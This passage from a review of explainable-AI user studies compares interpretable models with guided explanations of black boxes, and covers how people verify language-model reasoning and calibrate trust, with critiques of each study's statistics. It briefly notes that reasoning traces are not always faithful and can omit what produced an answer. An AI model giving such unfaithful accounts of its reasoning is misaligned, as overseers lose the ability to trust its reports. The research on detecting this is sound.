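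Cheng and colleagues report that interaction added about 2.1 correct answers and took 4.75 more minutes, and that a visible calculation added about 1.1 correct answers. These figures are probably a little too high, because they match the group averages only if the control group, which had the lowest score, counts as a static page with a hidden calculation. Among the four interfaces alone, interaction added 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers, still more than the 0.6 to 0.8 from a visible calculation, and took a little over four more minutes.

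Cheng and colleagues also write that all four interfaces led to significantly better scores than the control page, but their results table contradicts this. Users of the static page with the hidden calculation scored only about half an answer higher than the control group, a difference that is not statistically significant. Scrolling through applicants and decisions apparently taught people little more than a list of inputs did.

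Participants with an interactive page also rated their understanding higher. Those who could see the calculation scored better on the test but did not rate their understanding higher. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may be because the chart shows people how complicated the model is. By contrast, participants with more technical literacy rated their understanding higher but did not answer more questions correctly. Trust in the model was about the same in all five groups.

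People learned more from the interactive page with the hidden calculation (6.9) than from the static page with the visible one (6.0), which is the most relevant comparison for choosing between the two routes. But with about 40 people in each group, a gap of about one answer is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce, and the paper does not report a statistical test of it. The group with both the interactive page and the visible calculation did best.

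The interactive pages may also have had an unfair advantage. Cheng and colleagues write that participants used the interfaces to answer the quiz. If the page stayed open, people with an interactive version could have entered some of the changes described in the questions and read off the result. Being able to do that would help a refused applicant, but correct answers found this way are weaker evidence that people had learned how the model works.

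Mindlin and colleagues also object that Cheng and colleagues did not measure how well people could guess the model's behaviour beforehand. This omission is less serious than it sounds, because random assignment should have spread the good guessers roughly evenly across the groups, and the control group's score shows that people could get about 4.6 answers right through common sense and luck.

### Does interaction help, or does it just supply more information?

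People who can edit an applicant's details can see hundreds of decisions and choose more useful ones, whereas a static page shows only those its designer picked. Someone who scrolls through 20 past loan decisions may never see two applicants who differ only in their missed payments, but someone using an interactive page can create that pair in seconds. Cheng and colleagues' participants may therefore have learned more because they saw more decisions, and a static page with well-chosen pairs might have worked just as well.

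Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tried to separate the effects of control and information. They gave 64 students of technical subjects half an hour with a random forest whose inputs were labelled only A to E. A, B and C affected the outcome, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it. Participants chose one of ten cases, and the software listed ten sets of changes that would reverse the model's prediction. Everyone could ask for new sets as often as they liked.

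The groups differed only in who controlled the search settings for these counterfactual explanations. In one group, the settings never changed. In another, the software varied them at random. The third group could use sliders to make each input more or less likely to appear in the suggested changes, or to exclude it.

| Group | Objective understanding (of 10) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Frustration |
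|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 7.73 | 4.27 | 9.3 |
| Random settings | 7.67 | 3.52 | 7.9 |
| Sliders | 7.43 | 3.05 | 12.8 |

The differences in objective understanding could easily be due to chance. People with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, measured by cases selected and explanations requested, but they learned no more. They were also the most frustrated and rated their own understanding lowest. Kölmel and colleagues think the sliders took up attention people could have given the model.

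This doesn't show that interaction in general is useless, because the study had no static page for comparison. It compared different amounts of control, and even the group with fixed settings could pick cases and request more explanations. The controls also differed from those in the admissions study, where the sliders changed the applicant's details, although Kölmel and colleagues describe them as setting weights for the explanation. Changing an applicant's debt ratio shows directly how the model responds to debt, while making debt less likely to appear in a list of suggestions does not.

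The sample was also small. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the sliders could have lowered scores by up to 1.2 points or raised them by up to 0.6, compared with fixed settings. With only five inputs, most participants did fairly well whichever interface they used, which left less room for a better one to help.

Mindlin and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that interaction can help without extra information. The people who picked their own questions saw all or part of the information in the full written report, yet they did clearly better in the final test than those given the whole report (p = 0.004). Before any explanations, the two groups had predicted the model's outputs about equally well. Those who picked questions did not rate their understanding or confidence higher than the other group did.

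The main weakness is that Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107, 53 who picked questions and 54 who read the report. They dropped people who did not finish, failed attention checks or rushed. They also dropped anyone who justified their final answers by referring to "work-life balance", an attribute they had filled with random values. But people could rely on a meaningless attribute because they misunderstood the model, not only because they were inattentive. Removing them would have hidden part of the difference between the groups if the written report led more people to make this mistake, or exaggerated it if the dialogue did.

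Participants who asked more questions about single inputs, especially about what would happen if one of them changed, tended to understand the model better (r = 0.51). Those who understood it best typically began by asking which inputs mattered most and then tried changing particular ones, while the weakest more often started with the changes. More diligent people may simply ask more questions and also do better on tests. Still, the order the strongest participants followed matches that of the loan screens, which give the main reasons first and then let the applicant try a change. If users could choose what to ask, many might skip the useful questions about changes, since both the strongest and the weakest participants rated the answers to these as the least useful.

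A study of car insurance prices, *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022), found no such benefit. The researchers tested four versions of an interface on 80 people with no expertise in insurance or AI. Every version showed how each input had affected a customer's price. Some versions added context, such as how the system works, why an insurer cares about a given input, and which of the customer's details the model ignores. Some let users explore by rearranging the list of inputs and viewing examples of how the price would vary with other values.

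Exploration raised users' satisfaction but did not significantly improve their objective understanding. Context also raised satisfaction, and its improvement in understanding was close to significant. Combining the two brought no additional benefit. The result for context suggests that people sometimes need an ordinary explanation of the subject more than another control.

These experiments suggest that interaction helps when it lets users ask the model their own questions, and that control over how the software generates or arranges explanations helps little. The insurance study doesn't fit this pattern perfectly, because its exploratory versions also showed the effects of changes. But its users looked at examples for each input, whereas the admissions pages let people test any applicant they could think of.

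### Reading rules and weights

How much people gain from seeing a model's calculation depends on its form. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared decision trees with weighted sums in an experiment with 340 people. Another 300 had failed a short comprehension check, so the results cover only people who could already read the explanations at a basic level, roughly half of those recruited.

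Participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes of each. Rawshan and colleagues called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants could not rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms. One group saw a small decision tree, another saw weights, and a third saw sometimes one and sometimes the other. For a given dataset, all three groups had the same neural network and otherwise the same interface. The trees and weights were post-hoc approximations of the network, so the study tested how well people read these two forms, and no participant used an inherently interpretable model.

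Participants made 40 predictions, some with the explanation on the screen and some from memory, and learned the right answer each time. Rawshan and colleagues chose the cases so that the explanations agreed with the network 90 percent of the time. Someone who read the explanations perfectly would therefore score 90 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

People who could see the tree correctly predicted the model's output for 78.7 percent of the mushrooms and 74.8 percent of the wines. Those working from memory got 63.9 percent right on each. Seeing the weights rather than remembering them made no significant difference. People remembering weights got 72.3 percent of the wines right, compared with 63.9 percent for people remembering a tree. When the explanation was visible, the tree led to better predictions for mushrooms, with 78.7 percent correct against 65.6 percent for weights.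 The patterns in the mushroom data are less linear, and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

The loan example suggests why trees are harder to remember. To use the bank's small decision tree from memory, an applicant needs the exact thresholds (a debt ratio of 20 percent, an income of 55,000, five years in the job) and the branch each belongs to. Forgetting one can lead to a wrong prediction. With the weighted sum, someone who remembers only that missed payments hurt a lot and income helps will still be right about many applicants.

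Rawshan and colleagues saw both kinds of reasoning when they asked 24 students to think aloud. Some multiplied the weights by the values, at least roughly, although one complained that "the exact math involved is too complicated for me". Others ignored the numbers and judged by which attributes looked high and whether each counted for or against. People followed the path through a tree easily while they could see it, but some later compared a value with a threshold from the wrong part of the tree.

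In another 40 trials, participants had to change one attribute so that the network would switch to the other class. For wine, they succeeded 43.6 percent of the time with weights and 26.8 percent with a tree. For mushrooms, success rates did not differ significantly between the two forms. Many participants seem to have just repeated a change they had made before. Rawshan and colleagues used a computer simulation of participants' reasoning to estimate that this happened in about 43 percent of the trials with trees.

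But some of the failures were not the readers' fault. They were told to change the attribute as little as possible, and a change counted only if it switched the neural network's own output. Someone could read the tree correctly, move a wine's alcohol content just past the tree's threshold, and still fail because the network switched at a different value. In the simulation, larger changes succeeded more often, as one would expect if the explanations put the boundary in slightly the wrong place. An inherently interpretable model does not have this problem, because the threshold the user sees is the one the model applies. People would probably do better on this task with such a model, though the study cannot show how much better.

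People's results were not significantly worse with the larger trees and longer lists of weights than with the smaller ones, but even the larger versions had at most three levels of questions or six weights. In the apartment-price experiments, people found a visible model easiest to simulate when it had few inputs.

### Comparing readable models with black boxes

The experiments so far changed the interface or the explanation and kept the model the same. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared different models. Some predicted whether a Portuguese student would fail the final year of high school, and others predicted whether a house near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. The researchers recruited 168 education workers for the first task and 168 real estate workers for the second.

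Each participant saw one readable model and one black box, in random order. The readable model was either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula. The black box was a random forest, with or without a feature attribution for the individual case. All explanations were static, and everyone also saw a ranking of the model's most important inputs. For each model, participants predicted the output for one student or house. Then, for a second student or house, they named the input that mattered most to the model overall.

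Interpretable models and black boxes did not differ significantly on either task, but participants found the interpretable models more confusing. Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may be as explainable as interpretable models, possibly because extra information overloads people.

The evidence for this is rather limited, since each person answered only one question of each kind per model. The lack of a significant difference also does not mean that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. The combined result leaves out differences between particular models. In the housing survey, people who saw the random forest without attributions predicted its output significantly worse than people who saw the decision tree. With attributions, predictions for the forest were about as accurate as those for the tree.

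Participants could also answer the prediction question without understanding the model. A teacher who learns that first-year grades matter most can guess that a student with poor grades will fail, whether the model is a tree, a formula or a random forest. Bell and colleagues could not rule this out because all their attributes were named. The question about the most important input was especially easy for black-box users, because the ranking gave them the answer and they had no diagram or formula to distract them.

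The decision tree did cause trouble on that question. Of the 76 people who saw the tree in the housing survey, 30 chose the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground and 20 its grade, a rating of its construction and design. So whichever answer was right, at least 46 were wrong. By contrast, 71 of the 84 who saw the linear regression chose grade. Bell and colleagues found that people often picked the input at the top of the tree, or one at the end of a branch, even though the ranking gave a different answer.

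The usual importance scores measure how much each input improves the predictions across the whole tree, so an input that appears several times further down can score higher than the one at the top. In the bank's tree, though, every applicant has to answer the first question, which is about missed payments, so many people would reasonably call that the most important input. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some participants also misread the question and named the input that mattered most for the particular house or student.

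Confused participants made worse predictions, which is part of the case for information overload. However, people who find the whole subject difficult would both report more confusion and make more mistakes, so this finding does not show that the extra information confused them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study did better when they could see the calculation, even though they did not feel they understood more.

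### Reading too much into a correct explanation

People can also draw conclusions that a correct explanation does not support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, 200 people in the UK, most without a technical background, looked at explanations of a logistic regression or a decision tree that predicted the risk of illnesses such as diabetes from seven health measurements. Both models were readable, so the researchers could make sure that every explanation was exact and that any misunderstanding came from the reader or the presentation.

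Every participant saw four static explanations: the model itself, as a formula or a tree diagram; a bar chart of how important each input was to the whole model; a plot of how one person's prediction would change with two of the inputs; and a counterfactual explanation. For each explanation, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. One statement could be checked against the explanation. The other went beyond it, so the correct answer was "impossible to infer".

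A typical trap paired the bar chart with the claim that more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart shows how much insulin matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the risk. A chart for the loan score could likewise give income and missed payments bars of similar length without showing that one raises the score and the other lowers it.

Participants judged the checkable statement correctly 85 percent of the time with the plot, 68 percent with the bar chart, 53 percent with the counterfactual and 50 percent with the model itself. Guessing among the three options would have given about 33 percent. The 50 percent result is the most worrying for inherently interpretable models, because those participants had the entire model in front of them and could have checked the statement against it.

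Far fewer people recognised the statements that went beyond the explanation. The rate was highest for the counterfactual, at 39 percent, and significantly lower for the other three. The plot and the bar chart were the easiest to read correctly, but people also easily read too much into them. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who accepted the unsupported statement were more confident than those who did not.

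The exact percentages depend on the statements, because each explanation had only one statement of each type and some may have been harder than others. People may also avoid answering "cannot infer" because it feels like giving up, but that reluctance alone would not explain why those who answered incorrectly were more confident.

These mistakes matter for both routes. A bank with a readable model still has to present it, and if it replaces the formula with a simple chart, applicants may understand the chart but draw false conclusions from it. A guided interface could address this, for instance by asking applicants right after the chart whether a higher debt ratio would help their application. Participants in this study got no such guidance, so it is unclear how many mistakes it would prevent.

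### The missing comparison

None of the studies described here compares a guided walkthrough of a black box with an equally accurate interpretable model that people read without guidance. Mindlin and colleagues came closest to providing guidance, with a cycle of guess, explanation and test, but both of their groups went through it. Kölmel and colleagues recommend guided controls, with prompts that direct people to informative changes, and *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* also argues for structured exploration. These suggestions are reasonable, but neither paper compares a structured version with an unstructured one.

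A proper test would need two equally accurate models. If the black box were more accurate, its decisions would agree more often with what people already know, and participants could predict them better without learning anything from the walkthrough. The what-if screens would have to run the real black box, because otherwise an unfaithful explanation could cause a poor result. Two more groups, one with a guided readable model and one with an unguided black box, would help separate the effect of the model from that of the guidance.

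The test should leave some inputs unnamed, to limit the use of common sense, and participants should answer with the interface closed so that they cannot look up the result. Some questions should be about cases very unlike those in the walkthrough. A readable rule covers every possible applicant, while a walkthrough shows only a few, so a test limited to similar cases would favour the walkthrough.

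The walkthrough would plausibly do better on small changes to a familiar case, which is what a refused applicant most needs to know about. The readable model should do better on unusual cases, such as the heavily indebted applicant with an income of 300,000, which would matter more to an auditor. But that depends on people working through the rule. In the admissions study, participants who had a static page with the full calculation in view answered only about half of the questions correctly.

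## Which route helps users catch the AI's mistakes?

Predicting a model's output is a different skill from noticing when that output is wrong, as when the loan rule approves the heavily indebted applicant earning 300,000. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's weights helps people notice such mistakes. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

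### The apartment with three bathrooms

In these apartment-price experiments, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size, maintenance fee and distance from the subway. The linear regression used either all eight or only two of them, with its weights visible or hidden. The two-input model was short enough to memorise:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

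The two models' prices, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for every apartment in the test except one. Differences in behaviour between the groups therefore had to come from what people could see of the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 online workers practised on ten apartments and learned what each had really sold for. They then went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten apartments were ordinary. The last two had a single bedroom but two and three bathrooms, and the researchers had invented the one with three. The two-input model priced it at

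350,000 × 3 + 1,000 × 726 − 260,000 = 1,516,000

With one bathroom the price would have been 816,000, so the model added 700,000 for two extra bathrooms in a home with one bedroom.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on the ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with hidden weights, even though participants would on average have done better on these apartments by copying the model.

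On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003), so seeing the weights made them worse at correcting the model's mistake. On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model's price, but an additional analysis found that people who saw the weights ended up further from the real price. A fifth group, which had no model, estimated this apartment's price better than the people with a model did, but did worse on the ordinary apartments.

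The second experiment divided all the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere in the United States. The 750 new participants behaved similarly. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices.

### Why would visible weights hide a mistake?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is information overload, where the numbers on the screen take up so much attention that people overlook the unusual number of bathrooms. The other is anchoring, where an earlier figure pulls later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, participants' guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they estimated the price themselves. People who could see the weights guessed accurately, so they had a figure close to 1.5 million in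 front of them. Those who could not guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before learning about the model. They then saw the apartments again, with their own first estimate beside the model's. This time, showing the model's weights made no significant difference to how well people corrected its estimate for either odd apartment. Both explanations fit this result, because participants had already looked at each apartment without distraction and now had their own estimate as an anchor.

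The fourth experiment separated the two explanations better. Its 800 participants did not guess the model's predictions, so they had no guess to anchor on. All of them saw the two-input model, with its weights either visible or hidden. The experiment reused the three-bathroom apartment and added an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at 1.14 million. For both apartments, half the participants also saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account.

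Without the message, people with visible weights again corrected both prices less than people with hidden weights (p < 0.001 for each). The message led people to correct the prices more, and the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant for either apartment.

Anchoring on one's own guess therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Information overload is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because nobody measured what participants had noticed. Besides drawing attention to the bathrooms, the message implied that they were a reason to doubt the price, which would have helped people who had noticed the bathrooms but trusted the model to account for them.

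Too much information is also a doubtful explanation for why people missed the mistake. If it were the cause, people should have missed it more often with eight weights than with two, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect of the number of inputs on people's ability to detect the mistake. Two weights and a constant are not much to take in. Perhaps the formula leads people to look in the wrong place. Someone checking that three bathrooms come to 1,050,000 has little reason to look at the number of bedrooms, which the two-input model ignores. If so, a designer would do better to point out what the model leaves out than to hide its weights.

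### Asking first and flagging odd cases

Asking for an estimate first and showing a warning are changes to the presentation, so a guided interface could easily include them. A bank could ask the loan officer for a decision on the first screen, before revealing the model's score. If the applicant had an income of 300,000 and a debt ratio of 95 percent, the next screen could warn that very few past applicants had owed so much relative to their income. Neither change requires the officer to see the weights, so both would also work with a black box.

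The evidence for asking first is weaker than the evidence for the warning. It comes from comparing the third experiment with the earlier ones, which also differed in other ways, such as the amount of practice. The evidence for the warning comes from random assignment within one experiment. But the researchers attached the warning only to apartments they had chosen because the model overpriced them, so the warning was correct every time. A bank would need a program to find unusual applications. The program would flag some that the model had scored sensibly and miss mistakes on ordinary-looking applications, and officers who saw many needless warnings might start to ignore them.

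Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, and keeping the weights hidden until the user asks for them. They did not test either idea.

Visible weights did help the researchers find the mistake. They chose apartments with too many bathrooms because they could see that the model added 350,000 to its price estimate for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. An auditor reading a bank's rule could find mistakes the same way, and fixing the rule would correct every affected decision at once. The participants, like loan officers, judged one case after another, and in that job it is much easier to check the arithmetic than to question the formula.

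### Errors in rules and errors in arguments

The model's arithmetic for the three-bathroom apartment is correct, so a user could check every line and find nothing wrong. The price is too high because the formula does not match what buyers would pay, and a user needs some knowledge of apartments to see this.

Some errors in a written argument are visible on the page. Suppose a bank asks a language model to apply the loan rule to the original applicant, and in its reasoning trace a debt ratio of 35 percent takes away 12 points. Anyone with a copy of the rule can work out that the deduction should be 0.6 × 35 = 21 points, without knowing anything about lending. Checking an explanation step by step is a sensible way to find this kind of error, but it would not reveal that the rule should have had a cap on income.

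A user who finds an error in an argument also can't conclude that the answer is wrong. The slip would raise the applicant's total from 20 points to 29, but the application would still be refused. Traces are not always faithful, so even one without errors may leave out what produced the answer.

Experiments on how to display a language model's reasoning therefore test a different skill than the apartment experiments do. They also compare only ways of presenting the reasoning, because the language model is a black box in every condition.

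### Stepping through a solution

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared four ways of displaying solutions to grade-school maths problems. They had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write each solution and label every part, for example as a fact from the question, a formula or a calculation. In the faulty solutions, another label marked the step with the planted error. A language model then fitted the labelled solutions into a fixed page design for each format, which kept the reasoning the same across formats and the layout consistent between problems.

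The plain version showed the whole solution as paragraphs of text. The three stepped versions revealed it one step at a time. One used text, another used lines of simple program code with a panel that tracked the current values, and the third drew each quantity as a box and connected the boxes with arrows. All three had buttons for moving forwards and backwards, showed the problem and a short summary next to the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour. They were guided interfaces because the system set the order of the steps.

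The analysis covered 125 undergraduates, each of whom used one format to check ten solutions. Nine solutions contained an error, each of a different type, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a mistaken unit conversion. Students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
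| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Stepped code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Stepped graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The share of correct verdicts is hard to interpret. Nine in ten solutions were wrong, so a student who always answered "wrong" would have scored 90 percent, higher than any of the groups. How often students located the error is a better measure, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a random guess would have been right only about a fifth of the time. All three stepped displays were significantly better than plain text on this measure, with the clearest difference for the graph (p < 0.001).

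However, the paper reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for verdicts, location and time. Three sets of measurements would almost never produce identical values, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. This matters most for time, because Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between any two formats when they compared them in pairs, so there is no good evidence that the stepped displays were faster. The pairwise results for location have their own values and don't depend on the repeated figure, but such an error makes the whole analysis a little less trustworthy.

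The experiment also cannot show that the steps themselves helped. The colours, the summary and the side-by-side layout might account for much of the improvement, because the plain version had none of them. A version that kept these features but showed the whole solution at once would have tested this.

The study also provides little evidence about false alarms, because each student saw only one correct solution. A display that made people suspicious of everything would have done well here, but in an office where the AI is usually right, it would make staff waste time looking for errors that did not exist.

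Finally, the students had all taken a maths course beyond high school, so most could presumably have solved these problems without help. Students who work out the right answer themselves know that a solution with a different answer is wrong, and only need to find the mistake. Many people consult an AI because they cannot work out the answer themselves.

### Drawing the argument as a graph

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, used harder questions and included fewer wrong AI answers. They had the language model GPT-5.4 set out its reasons for an answer as an argument map, a diagram that links premises to intermediate conclusions and then to the final one. From this map they produced a graph and a text version with headings and bullet points. The graph was an exploratory interface in which users could open and close branches and hover over a box to read its full wording. The text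 contained the same reasoning, so the comparison is cleaner than one between a coloured, annotated display and bare paragraphs.

The 204 participants worked on either verbal puzzles, such as finding the order of seven objects from clues, or visual ones, in which they completed a pattern of shapes. For each of 15 questions, they gave an answer, read the AI's reasons in one of the two formats, and could then change their answer. For five of the questions, the researchers had asked the model to justify a wrong answer.

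On verbal puzzles, participants who saw the graph followed the AI's wrong answers 14 percentage points less often than those who read the text, and replaced them with the right answer 13 points more often. On hard questions, the differences were 20 and 18 points. The graph showed no benefit on easy questions, but each participant saw only one easy question that the AI answered wrongly.

The graph hurt performance on visual puzzles. Participants who used it replaced wrong answers with right ones 23 points less often than those who read the text, and rejected the AI's correct answers 19 points more often. This is likely because the graph describes shapes in words, so users have to keep translating between it and the picture. Several participants asked for the explanation to mark the relevant parts of the picture directly. The graph probably helps with verbal puzzles because their clues and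 deductions are already statements that it can link together.

Participants' opinions contradicted these results. Those with verbal puzzles found the graph less satisfying and harder to use than the text, and felt they had learned less. Those with visual puzzles found the graph more satisfying, engaging and helpful, and spent less time on each question (28 seconds instead of 37). A bank that chose a display by asking its staff which they liked could easily pick the one with which they would miss more mistakes.

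*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) describes a display that splits a language model's reasoning trace into self-contained steps. Users can click on part of a step to see what it depends on. If they correct a mistake, the model keeps the earlier steps and rewrites the rest. The main support for the design is a questionnaire, in which participants rated the display as more useful and easier to use than an ordinary trace. The design is sensible, but those ratings are weak evidence that it would help people catch more errors.

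On verbal puzzles, Wang and colleagues found that the graph reduced over-reliance mainly among people who said they enjoy thinking hard. These people also became more likely to reject correct answers when they had the graph. So a graph may help people who are willing to trace the links find errors in an argument, but do little for everyone else.

### Does more structure always help?

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* that some ways of organising a reasoning trace may make checking harder. Their 50 participants, recruited in university classes, looked for planted errors in six kinds of reasoning written by GPT-5. The problems included grade-school maths, logic puzzles and questions that required combining facts from several texts.

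With ordinary step-by-step text, 21 of the 22 people who pointed to a faulty step picked the right one. Breaking the problem into smaller questions worked nearly as well, with 19 of 21 correct. When the language model first wrote a plan and then carried it out, only 12 of 21 picked the right one, yet this version received the most votes for being helpful overall.

False alarms seemed more common with the organised versions, but the numbers are small. Two of 26 people saw a non-existent error in ordinary text, compared with five of 26 for the version with a plan and five of 24 for the smaller questions. If three people had answered differently, ordinary text and the version with a plan would have had the same result.

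These results are compatible with the benefit of stepped displays in the maths experiment. That experiment presented the same solution in every format, whereas Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each kind of reasoning, so the wording, length and planted errors varied too. None of their formats had buttons or colours. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could use one version to check another. The ordinary text contained no planted errors in the questions that combined facts from several texts, so its excellent result comes only from the maths and logic questions. Still, the study casts doubt on the idea that adding headings, plans and sub-questions to a trace automatically makes it easier to check.

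### When users cannot solve the problem themselves

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), is the most demanding test that used answers people could not check. The researchers gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek's R1, half of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

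Participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with one addition, which was the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a separately written argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are derived from the paper's other figures.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
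|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table only partly supports this. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 2, so people who saw it became somewhat better at telling them apart. They judged the same share of answers correctly as people who saw arguments on both sides.

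But the trace did not help people reject wrong answers. Presenting arguments on both sides was the only addition that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers in this sample, from 53 to 47 percent. Each figure is based on roughly 100 judgements, so chance could explain the difference. Even in the best groups, people were right only 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

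Students checking grade-school maths located most of the planted errors, so the contrast is large. The main reason is probably the difficulty of the problems, but the errors also differed. R1 made its own mistakes on the exam problems, and these may be harder to spot than an error researchers planted in one step of an otherwise sound solution.

Length adds to the problem. A grade-school solution with seven steps fits on a small graph, but traces for hard problems can have more than a hundred steps, including abandoned attempts and corrections. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a display called ReasonDiag for such traces. A program splits the trace into sentences and identifies the earlier sentences each one relies on. It then checks factual claims against web searches and uses logic software to test whether conclusions follow. The display marks suspected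 errors in red and draws links to the later steps they affect.

In one trace of 97 steps, a mathematics student started from the final answer and followed the red links back to a subtraction in which the model had failed to borrow from the thousands column. The 16 people who tried the display rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. However, there was no comparison group, and opinions of this kind proved unreliable with argument graphs. Participants found it easier to see which step was suspicious than to work out why it was wrong. Some complained that the links became impossible to follow when many steps depended on one another.

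The red marks do a similar job to the warning about unusual apartments, but most of them are wrong. On 13 traces that Chen and colleagues had checked by hand, the program found about 80 percent of the errors, but only about 31 percent of the steps it flagged were faulty. Many of the false alarms arose because the program misjudged one early step and then flagged the later steps that relied on it. Users can dismiss such a group of false alarms by checking the early step, if they know enough about the subject to see that it is sound.

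## How do the two routes affect trust and reliance?

Users who miss an AI's mistake are likely to act on it, and an explanation can make this more likely by raising their trust in the system. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust.

More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Suppose one bank's loan model is right 95 percent of the time and another's is right 60 percent of the time, and both banks add the same reassuring walkthrough. If loan officers at both banks come to trust their model heavily, the walkthrough has helped the bank with the accurate model and harmed the other. Misleading explanations can also gain people's trust, as they did in the bail experiment. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*,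 therefore argue that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the system performs.

Users also have to calibrate their trust case by case. An officer who knows that a model is right 70 percent of the time, but cannot tell which of its advice is wrong, can get 70 percent of decisions right by always following it. To do better with the model's help, the officer has to trust it less when it is wrong.

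### Four interfaces for the same loan advice

He and colleagues tested whether explanations help people do this. They asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, each with eleven facts such as the applicant's income and credit history. Participants first decided alone. They could then change their decision after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time.

Each of the five groups had 61 or 62 people. The control group got the advice without an explanation. One group used the exploratory dashboard described earlier and another used the guided chatbot, which offered the same five kinds of explanation. A fourth group used a chatbot that also asked people to compare the AI's reasons with their own. For example, if someone had named income, credit history and loan amount as the most important facts, it directed them to explanations of how the AI used those three. The last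 group could type any question to an agent built on the language model GPT-4. The agent ran the explanation methods and wrote up the results.

| Group | Correct decisions | Switched to correct advice (RAIR) | Kept a correct choice against wrong advice (RSR) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Guided chatbot | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
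| Chatbot using the person's own reasons | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
| Language-model agent | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

All four interfaces made people more willing to follow the AI. When people first disagreed with it, those without explanations switched to its answer 31 percent of the time, compared with 57 or 58 percent for those using any of the interfaces. But the interfaces made people more likely to follow both wrong and correct advice, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). No group's average accuracy reached the 70 percent that people would have achieved by always copying the AI.

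The guided chatbot was the only interface with a significantly higher RAIR than the control group. However, it did not differ significantly from the dashboard on any measure of reliance, and its sessions took 18 minutes longer. This comparison is the experiment's closest test of guidance against free exploration, and guidance brought no clear benefit.

Asking people to compare reasons did not help much either. He and colleagues had hoped it would make people think more critically about the advice, but reliance and trust were about the same as with the ordinary guided chatbot. The language-model agent did worst. People who used it kept correct choices significantly less often than people with the dashboard, and were worse than all the other interface groups at picking out the facts that most affected the AI's advice. They may have spent some of their extra time waiting, because the agent called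 the language model about 13 times per application.

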